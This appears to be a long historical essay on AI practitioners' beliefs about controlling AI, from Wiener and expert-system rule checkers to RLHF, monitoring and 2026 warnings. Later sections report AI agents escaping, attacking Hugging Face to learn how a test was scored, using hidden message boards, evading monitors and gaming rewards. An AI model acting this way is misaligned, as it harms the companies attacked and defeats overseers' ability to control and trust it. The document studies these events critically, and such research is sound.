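Samuel was therefore right about where the goal came from, and Wiener was right that the programmer could not predict the moves. Samuel's position is harder to defend for language models. OpenAI's engineers wrote the training procedure that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but they did not want flattery. GPT-4o is therefore a counterexample to Samuel's claim, unless everything that follows from a training procedure counts as the programmer's intention, in which case the claim is true of any program and should reassure nobody.

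Wiener's point about speed also has limits, because it matters most when people cannot undo the damage. OpenAI could bring back the old GPT-4o. The point applies better to the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which the company took months to notice.

Neither Wiener nor Samuel seems to have persuaded the other. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown them largely unjustified. Samuel had left IBM for Stanford long before then, so loyalty to a company that sold computers and had an interest in calming the public cannot fully explain his view.

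Samuel also thought that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, when he wrote that the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will of the machine. Wiener made a similar argument in 1960. In a 1949 draft article for The New York Times, quoted by Pessimists Archive, he had warned that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". From 2016 onwards, AI Impacts presented researchers with an almost identical argument by Stuart Russell.

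### The panels of 1984 and 2009

Early AI researchers often hoped for human-level machines within a few decades. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems. At the 1984 conference of AAAI, the main American society for AI research, a panel discussed whether that excitement would end badly.

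The transcript *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) opens with Drew McDermott of Yale describing a worst case in which, within five years, the big government projects fail, the start-ups go bankrupt and nobody can get money for AI. Some people already called this the "AI Winter". Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried that large companies were staffing their AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject, and that the companies' presidents would be disappointed and complain to senior defence officials. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticised the belief that simple designs would become intelligent if engineers made them bigger. He summed up that belief as "Let's run 30,000 rules", at a time when XCON had about 2,500.

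John McDermott, who had built R1, was less worried. He knew some customers expected a successful AI system never to make a mistake, but he thought they would become better informed when it did, and he saw no reason for them to withdraw their money. Interest in expert systems collapsed within a few years, so he was too optimistic about the customers.

All these speakers feared that AI would do too little. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science magazine, raised the public's fears, but his term "Frankenstein Anxiety" meant the fear of losing one's job to a computer. He told the researchers that if people expected physicists to be concerned about arms control, they could reasonably expect AI researchers to be concerned about the effects of their own work. The panel didn't discuss runaway machines, but this is weak evidence of what the speakers thought about them, because Drew McDermott had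 asked about expectations, funding and the press.

A later AAAI panel addressed loss of control directly. AAAI asked it to examine the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about AI's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell led the panel. Its members included Greg Cooper, who had led the pneumonia study, and Thomas Dietterich, who later criticised AI Impacts' questions about extinction. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

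Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about "large-scale loss of control" and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Some panel members wanted public outreach to explain why such outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable.

The interim report gives few reasons for that comfort. The clearest is the slow pace of AI progress. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances, while AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, and on programs that could better explain their reasoning. Its members evidently expected engineers to be surprised by their systems now and then, but did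 not expect those surprises to add up to a loss of control.

A month before the interim report came out, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), in The New York Times, described a group of computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research. The panel as a whole was trying to calm people down, though some of its members may well have been alarmed.

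In the slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason he gave was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Deep neural networks had made this possible, which many researchers had not anticipated because they had given up on such networks. Selman now suggested setting provable limits on what a system could do and using separate AI programs to monitor it while it ran. He did not cite any failure of control as a reason for the change, so faster progress may have been enough to worry researchers.

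### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted the Test of Time Award for an earlier paper at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). In his talk he compared machine learning to alchemy, saying that researchers were getting results with methods they did not understand.

Yann LeCun, who had helped develop modern neural networks and led AI research at Facebook, objected publicly in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built steam engines before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and telescopes before there was a theory of optics. In his view, theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only after somebody has made it useful. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers who insisted on mathematical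 guarantees had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years even though the networks worked.

LeCun's history is mostly sound, although his example of radio partly counts against him. Radio came before information theory, as he wrote, but physicists had predicted radio waves before anybody built a transmitter. The steam engine is also a slightly awkward example for someone arguing that it is safe to build first, because early boilers often exploded.

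Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* was milder than his speech. In it, he said the problem was teaching, not missing theory. He thought experts like LeCun had built up good intuitions by running many experiments, but the field looked like magic to newcomers. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let people share what they had learned. He accepted that alchemy was useful, and Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying it is "fine" for photo-sharing services, but he worried that engineers had begun to use the same methods for more important things.

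François Chollet, another Google researcher, agreed with Rahimi. In an article that MindBlog (2018) excerpts, he complained that people tuned their systems by "folklore and magic spells". His example was the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move after each error. Engineers had favourite ways of choosing it but could not say why one was better than another.

In 2018 Rahimi and his colleagues suggested remedies including ablation studies, in which researchers delete one part of a system at a time to find out what each contributes, and sliced analysis, in which they break down a score to check whether improving one area has made another worse. Suppose a network labels 900 daytime photographs and 100 night photographs, and gets 90 per cent of each right. A new version gets 94 per cent of the daytime ones right but only 60 per cent of the night ones. The total number right rises from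 900 to 906, so an engineer who looked only at the total would install the new version.

LeCun and Rahimi agreed that researchers could not fully explain why their methods worked. They disagreed about how much this mattered, and the argument has continued. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon called a 2024 keynote talk "A lukewarm defense of alchemy", as listed under Kolter (2024), *Is this really science?*

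### Hinton, Bengio and Bowman in 2023

In 2017 LeCun took offence at the charge that researchers did not understand their methods. In April 2023 Samuel Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, presented much the same charge as a basic fact in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, written partly for people outside the field. He wrote that important behaviours emerge unpredictably as developers spend more on training, that there are no reliable techniques for steering the models, and that experts cannot yet interpret what happens inside them. These problems are more serious because, as he also wrote, the models predictably become more capable with more investment.

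Bowman's account is more believable because companies do not normally advertise that nobody can reliably steer the kind of product they sell. But Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes these problems seriously, so his candour was unlikely to embarrass his employer.

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on back-propagation, left Google the following month. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that GPT-4 and similar models had changed his mind, and that part of him now regretted his life's work. SiliconANGLE (2023) adds that he wanted researchers to slow down until they had a way to control the technology.

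Hinton had another reason besides the pace of progress. He had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton had spent years trying to make networks more like brains because he assumed this would make them better. He now suspected that they already had an advantage. If 10,000 copies of a network are each trained on different data, they can combine what they have learned by sharing changes to their weights. People have to explain things to one another in words, which is much slower.

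Geoffrey Hinton's opinion about control itself had changed much less. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He expected the problem to come much later and continued his research.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also became alarmed in 2023. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but that summer he told the US Senate that it might arrive within two decades, perhaps within a few years. He argued that even if researchers learned how to build a safe system, somebody could still build an unsafe one, by mistake or on purpose. He also acknowledged that scientists find it painful to accept that their own work might do harm. That is a reason to give some extra weight to people who change their minds in this direction,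 though their forecasts may still be wrong.

### Reasons for confidence

Bengio and Hinton did not persuade LeCun. He is often described as an optimist, but in 2023 he was telling audiences that the usual kind of language model, which writes one token at a time, is "not controllable". He argued that errors build up from token to token, much as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of leading the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of 100 tokens stays on course 37 per cent of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never does. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a model cannot recover, since models now often notice and correct their mistakes. One of the OpenAI employees who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 described the models' software engineering as superhuman, a level they could not have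 reached if errors built up in this way.

LeCun thinks engineers should build a different kind of AI, which plans its actions to meet explicit objectives, including safety limits. He regards making it safe as ordinary engineering, like making jet engines safe. This design might give developers firmer control than they have over language models, but someone still has to choose the right objectives, and the explicit objective in Wiener's bottle factory example was the wrong one.

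LeCun has not softened his view since. "AI sucks," he told a full hall in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he grants that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, but insists that they offer no path to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company, AMI Labs, is developing the alternative. But he held much the same opinion while working for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models.

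Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system's ability is separate from its power. In their view, people decide what a system may do, however capable it is, and hospitals and banks are slow to trust unproven systems with important decisions. A machine that took its instructions as literally as the one in Wiener's factory would fail at small tasks first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. Developers can also limit permissions, monitor systems and add automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other technology.

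The attack on Hugging Face counts against part of this argument, because OpenAI's agents got access to the internet even though OpenAI had not given it to them. It supports another part, because better monitoring of the usual kind would probably have caught them. Much depends on whether companies take such precautions before or after an accident.

Some people responsible for safety inside the laboratories have also been optimistic. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022. He thought it would be enough to align a model that was good at alignment research and let it help with the rest, though he did not claim to know how to align a superhuman system. He argued that people could check the model's work because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, just as following a proof is usually easier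 than finding it. But people do not always judge well. Many ChatGPT users, for example, liked answers that flattered them.

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and later joined Anthropic. His complaint was about the company's priorities, so it does not show that he had become less hopeful about the technical problem.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders are right to be concerned when they learn that developers do not understand their own systems. But recent advances had made him more hopeful that researchers could learn to look inside models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He wanted tools that could reliably detect most problems by 2027. In the AuditBench tests the following year, however, tools of this kind often did no better than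 chatting with the model.

### The warnings of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which would create "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work, but did not ask anyone to stop or to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

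In September two former Anthropic safety researchers said that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's existence was getting too little attention. Days later, Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. His warning can be checked sooner than most warnings about AI, which concern events decades away. If no takeover happens in that time, people will still disagree about whether he was wrong or the safeguards worked.

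Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he had put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He seems to have become considerably more worried since then, though "high" is too vague to show exactly how much his estimate has risen.

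Selman and Hinton mainly cited their surprise at what AI could do, while Christiano pointed to a fault in how developers specify what they want. He had a good example from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company to learn how their test was scored.

Sceptics can answer that people had removed some of the usual protections before these incidents, as ABC News mentions. LeCun's view implies a broader objection, that language models will not take over the world because they cannot reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, this is a reasonable objection to Christiano's forecast but a weaker one to Amodei's, since a swarm of agents might do a lot of damage online while still being worse than people at many other things.

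### Fame, risk and signatures

Most of this record comes from a few famous people. Hinton's opinion made headlines around the world because he was already well known, whereas nobody asked the engineers who kept XCON running about the future of humanity. Reporters also simplify what these people said. ABC News reported in 2026 that Wiener had warned of machines seeking "to accomplish their own objectives", but in his 1960 article he worried mostly about machines that pursue the objectives people give them.

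Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about technology, sees a pattern in which the press takes experts' alarming predictions seriously while people dismiss those who disagree as mouthpieces for industry. The comparison between Samuel and LeCun is fair in that both worked for large companies when they first spoke up. But a prediction that failed in 1960 is weak evidence about a similar one in 2026, because the machines are so different.

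People inside companies have had reasons to keep quiet. In a post quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had acted very responsibly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI, six of them anonymously. Two years later, chief executives and chief scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names. Some of the increase in publicly expressed worry since 2024 may therefore come from people who were already worried and now felt able to admit it.

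Executives' warnings are harder to interpret, because telling people that your product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the world also tells investors that it is powerful. Rules that slow everyone down hurt a leading company less than slowing down alone would, and may hold back its rivals. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but it makes his statements weaker evidence of what he believes than they would be if he had something to lose by making them.

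Open letters raise a further problem, because people can sign the same text for different reasons.

| Date | Statement | Request | Belief about control in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control the newest systems |
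| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | None |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it |

Someone who completely trusted engineers to control AI but feared its use by terrorists could have signed the May 2023 statement. The March 2023 letter and *Pacing the Frontier* do include a belief about control, but the letter is about systems that already existed, while *Pacing the Frontier* is about a risk that might arise.

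Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave varied reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help people recognise that companies might need to coordinate. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world. Only 76 of the 1,171 signatories left a comment, so the reasons of the other 1,095 are unknown. Leike also signed, and a person who thinks alignment is solvable could consistently ask for more time to solve it.

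## How beliefs about control shaped safety work

If practitioners' beliefs about control mattered, they should have affected the safety work people did, which takes far more effort than signing an open letter. Safety work here means the research, tests and working rules intended to stop AI systems from doing what their developers do not want. But safety work could also change beliefs. For example, a company might start testing a model because a customer insists, and its engineers might begin to worry only when they see the results.

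If beliefs about control led to the safety work, three things should be true. People should have recorded the beliefs before the work began. They should have worked on the part of control they thought was missing, so someone who thought nobody could explain a network would study explanation rather than only build a better off switch. And the people who worried most should have done most of the work. Failing one of these tests makes beliefs a less likely cause, but passing all three would not prove that beliefs were the cause, since a commercial need can produce the same pattern.

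### Checking the rules of expert systems

Expert systems gave rise to a field of research on verification and validation. Much of it concerned programs that looked for faults in a set of rules without running them. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described an early one, which checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The researchers thought testing was essential but could rarely guarantee a rule base without errors, "even after hundreds of test runs". They also wanted a way to find faults before engineers had entered all of a new system's knowledge, because until then it often could not run even a simple case.

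The checker took all the rules that set the same value in the same situation, listed every combination of their conditions, and worked out which rules would apply to each. The table shows part of its output for one drug, Cytoxan, when the patient's blood counts are too low for a full dose.

| First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since heavy radiation? | Rules that apply | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
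| Yes | Yes | 67 and 667, which give the same dose | Redundancy |
| Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | Yes | 69 and 600, which give different doses | Conflict |
| No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 600 limits the dose to the previous one or 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, whichever is lower. Rule 69 applies the same limit, then reduces the result because of the low blood counts. If the previous dose was 240 and the reduction is a quarter, rule 600 gives 240 and rule 69 gives 180. The checker could not determine which dose was right, but it could show the engineer that someone had to choose between them.

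Three yes-or-no conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, and the table shows four of them. Twenty conditions would have more than a million. Some combinations are medically impossible, so an expert had to review the checker's suggestions. Suwa and colleagues reported that the checker proposed rules the cancer specialist had overlooked, and that most conflicts came from rules that engineers had assigned to the wrong treatment.

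Lockheed built more ambitious tools. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes one that also looked for unnecessary conditions and for chains of rules that led back to their starting point. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, describes another, EVA. Suppose one rule concludes that anything new and big is expensive, and a second that anything broken and big is not. The rules contradict each other only if something can be new, big and broken at once. EVA's logic checker asked the developer whether that was possible and stored the answer.

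Such tools could not check whether the knowledge was right. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) explained in *Expert system verification and validation* that an expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge, so the software can be free of bugs while the model is wrong. Lydiard (1992) noted in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation* that the checkers examined rules without running them, so they revealed nothing about how the rules behaved in use. The checkers would have passed the faulty circuit-board program, because no two of its rules contradicted each other.

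Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* found only five studies of how well these methods worked. In one, researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A simple checker found 19 to 38 per cent of them, depending on the stage of development at which the fault had entered, while testing with selected cases found 54 to 92 per cent. But the system was small enough for people to test every case, which is rarely possible in industry. In another study, people with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as people without one, in 18 per cent less time. In a third study, three tools together found at least 61 per cent of the faults planted in a 207-rule aerospace system.

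Preece concluded that collective knowledge of the methods' effectiveness was "very limited", even though researchers had spent well over a decade building tools to make expert systems more dependable. The studies used different systems, tools and faults, so nobody could combine their results.

### The NASA workshops

NASA and IBM surveyed expert system developers before designing training for them. French and colleagues wrote that before their survey, claims about the difficulty of checking expert systems rested on theory and limited personal experience, and nobody had shown that developers' practice needed improving. The survey showed that many developers did not know the existing methods, so the team created a four-day workshop that summarised more than 50 techniques and gave detailed guidance on the most useful. *Expert system verification and validation study* records five workshops in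 one contract period, with case studies for practice.

A few weeks after each course, the team contacted some of the students, who most often said they had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned. The team then offered direct help to two NASA projects. One was building a program to spot electrical faults on the space shuttle. In that group, the same flight controller was usually the expert, the developer and the user, and requirements were "more of an enemy than a friend". The developers considered testing finished once the program had passed about ten special cases.

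The team helped the developers draft requirements and a design, but left before formal testing began. The developers do not seem to have kept up the new methods as well as the team had hoped. The other project was meant to assess prototypes for the space station, but the station's design changed so much that no prototype was ever checked for correctness. French and colleagues called their results "moderately successful at best". They blamed the short engagement of six to eight months and the lack of any process that could make developers continue.

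People were worried before the workshops, which addressed the weaknesses that the survey had found. But most of them were not building the systems. The flight controllers thought of their programs as prototypes and saw little need for more checking.

The research on rule checkers fits the belief explanation less well. XCON's maintainers had the most trouble correcting it, and Lydiard noted that the checkers did not measure how clear a set of rules was or how easy it was to extend. Digital's own employees wrote RIME, a new rule language that addressed the maintainers' problem directly. They also had an obvious commercial reason to do so, since Digital needed XCON to configure its computers.

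Rule checkers probably attracted researchers partly because faults in rules were easy to define. A contradiction between two rules is clear-cut, so a researcher could write a program to find contradictions and publish how many it found. Counting the ways a program misrepresents a doctor's knowledge is much harder.

### From surprises to research problems

Researchers on trained networks took up problems that resembled earlier surprises.

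| Work | Part of control | Closest earlier surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Research on robustness, from 2013 | Prediction | Tiny changes to images that made networks mislabel them |
| DARPA's explainable AI programme, announced in 2016 | Explanation | The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", June 2016 | Specification and prediction | Evolved programs that met their goals in unwanted ways |
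| Learning from human preferences, June 2017 | Specification | The CoastRunners boat that circled instead of finishing |

The link between beliefs about control and safety work is clearest in research on robustness. Before 2013 few researchers worried that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and afterwards a great many tried to defend networks against such changes. But the amount of research is a poor measure of how worried they were, because anyone with a standard set of photographs could invent an attack or a defence and report its success rate. It was evidently easier to publish a defence than to build one that worked. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and defeated six completely and a seventh in part.

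DARPA wanted its programme to help military users, such as analysts who receive a recommendation from a network, understand the system and trust it to the right degree. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, had needed explanations to decide whether to use their network at all. An explanation that satisfies an analyst may not give the true reason for the network's output. Engineers surveyed at Microsoft in 2019 did not report explanation among their most common problems, so the demand for this work seems to have come more from a funder than from the people training networks.

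*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer (a *negative side effect*). If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover its camera (*reward hacking*). It should treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask people about every object (*scalable oversight*). It should try new ways to mop without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (*safe exploration*). And what it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (*distributional shift*).

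Only some of these problems came from recorded surprises. For reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues cited a circuit that was supposed to keep time but evolved into a radio, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They also described advertising systems that showed popular adverts in larger type, which made them more popular still. They acknowledged that side effects and reward hacking had received little study, possibly because systems were still too simple for these problems to matter much. They raised the concern about reward hacking six months before OpenAI published its best-known example, the CoastRunners boat.

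*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) chose its problems partly because they were "ready for experimentation today". It said that discussing extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal, could lead to needless speculation. This focus made the subject respectable to researchers who had no interest in superintelligence, but it may also have steered them towards problems they could test in a small simulation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases to find aspects that frameworks like the original do not adequately address. The original sorted accidents by the point in the technical design at which something went wrong, which left little room for causes outside the design, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

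One of the suggestions from 2016 that now look far-sighted was the *trip wire*, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone. Developers could then stop any system that exploited it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere. Developers in 2026 faced a similar problem with models that suspected they were being tested.

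### Learning from human preferences

Work that began with a worry about specification became the standard way of building AI products. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began with tasks such as scrambling an egg. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is not clear how to write a score for one using a robot's sensor data. The paper cited "Concrete Problems", which Amodei and Christiano had also worked on, on the danger of using a simple score instead.

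Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A program acts in a game or simulation, and training strengthens whatever earns a high predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign higher rewards to the clips that people prefer.

The reward predictor's total for each clip, *R*, gives the probability that a person will prefer clip 1:

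$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 2 and 1, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is about 73 per cent. The formula works like chess ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. If the person picks clip 2, training raises its total relative to clip 1's. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so that a single careless answer could not distort the predictor too much.

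The program needed too much practice for people to judge everything it did, so the reward predictor scored most of its behaviour and people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions. On simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real score. On Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons. Programs trained this way played some games as well as those trained on the score, but in Qbert the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

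A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says that its researchers also spent two hours writing a score for backflips by hand, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost $25, so human judgement had become cheap enough to use.

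The specification problem remained when researchers trained programs on human comparisons of behaviour. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people had to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changed. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The training depended on what evaluators could see, so OpenAI added lines to the picture to help them judge depth.

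This work passes all three tests. The worry was on record before the work began, the method was meant to address specification, and safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind did the research. But the researchers also gave a second reason from the outset. The method would let engineers use reinforcement learning on many more tasks, which a company with no concern for safety would also have wanted.

Commercial use followed five years later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. This time people compared different answers to customers' prompts instead of video clips. The resulting InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3. The researchers thought this was especially important because hundreds of applications already used such models. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

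People disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic gave RLHF most of the credit and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The post's author, who had worked on RLHF, replied that training on good written conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was easy to use. Commenters compared two successive OpenAI models and noted that only the second used a learned reward, but the models' training data may also have differed. If the critic is right, people who were worried about controlling AI helped speed up its development.

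Success also seems to have made some researchers more confident. Jan Leike, who helped develop the method in 2017, was optimistic about alignment by December 2022. Christiano, however, had become more worried by late 2026.

### Looking inside, testing and watching

Chris Olah, another co-author of "Concrete Problems", went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic. This research directly addresses the problem of explaining how models work. It was under way well before language models caused serious incidents, so beliefs rather than incidents probably did prompt it. Its results have been useful but uneven, as the "toxic persona" study and the AuditBench tests showed.

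Companies have relied more on testing models before release. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to the dangerous abilities its models showed in tests. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies set out what a company will do if a model can, for instance, give substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack. A company can follow such a policy without understanding how the model works.

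*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) shows how the field had come to divide its work. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of the main American laboratories, discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025. It sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The section on development uses the terms verification and validation, as expert-system researchers did. The third area covers monitoring systems in use and intervening when necessary, which had mattered much less for programs that only printed advice.

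Monitoring, in which software examines records of what agents do and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, became urgent after the attack on Hugging Face. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found several ways an agent could avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, although the agents' message boards had first appeared during training. OpenAI wrote the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

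OpenAI's leaders had talked for years about losing control of AI, but worry alone had not produced this safeguard. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a similar complaint from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said companies often run their most powerful models internally without important safeguards and before much safety testing. Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not say which. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

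Chan had just published a paper warning that AI might soon speed up its own development. According to Gioino, the paper's co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Some of the most worried people in the industry therefore held senior positions at these two companies, whose models had attacked other companies while safeguards were off. This is strong evidence against the idea that organisations do more safety work when their leaders are more worried.

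Outside assessors also gained better access that autumn. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies' arrangements make it harder for a company to conceal a loss of control, or to overlook one as OpenAI had with the first message board, though they do not make a model easier to control.

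Proposals to slow development are meant to give this work more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Such a delay would help only if companies could find serious faults in that time. In 2026, OpenAI took about three months after the Hugging Face attack to start monitoring all the relevant training runs.

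### How much safety research there is

Estimates of the amount of AI safety research depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2024 Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2 per cent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, or roughly 30,000 articles. It defined safety broadly and used software to identify the articles. Stephen McAleese counted staff at organisations that work explicitly on AI safety, and estimated the equivalent of 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025.

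These counts can't measure the same thing. Thirty thousand articles over six years is 5,000 a year, so 300 people would have had to write about 17 each per year. Most of the articles must have come from people outside the organisations that McAleese counted, such as academics who study the robustness of image classifiers. *The Singapore Consensus* uses another definition, research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". Learning from human preferences made AI both more trustworthy and more powerful. None of these counts covers the expansion of monitoring and outside assessment in late 2026.

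By any of these definitions, the share is small compared with the 70 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey who wanted safety research to have more priority. Most of those respondents presumably kept working on something else. People can reasonably want more cancer research without becoming oncologists, and in the same way, a change in opinion about AI safety may do little to change what researchers work on.

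Funding for safety work has not always followed beliefs about control either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to work on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team doing this work had never received close to that amount. By then both of its leaders, including Leike, had resigned.

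### Other reasons for the work

Regulation and other causes could have produced much of this work even if practitioners had been entirely confident. Preece's references show that the study in which people with tools found almost twice as many faults was done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an electricity industry institute. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, by 2025 AI regulations and company commitments already required companies to identify and assess risks. A laboratory may therefore test its models for dangerous abilities because the law requires it, whether or not its staff are worried.

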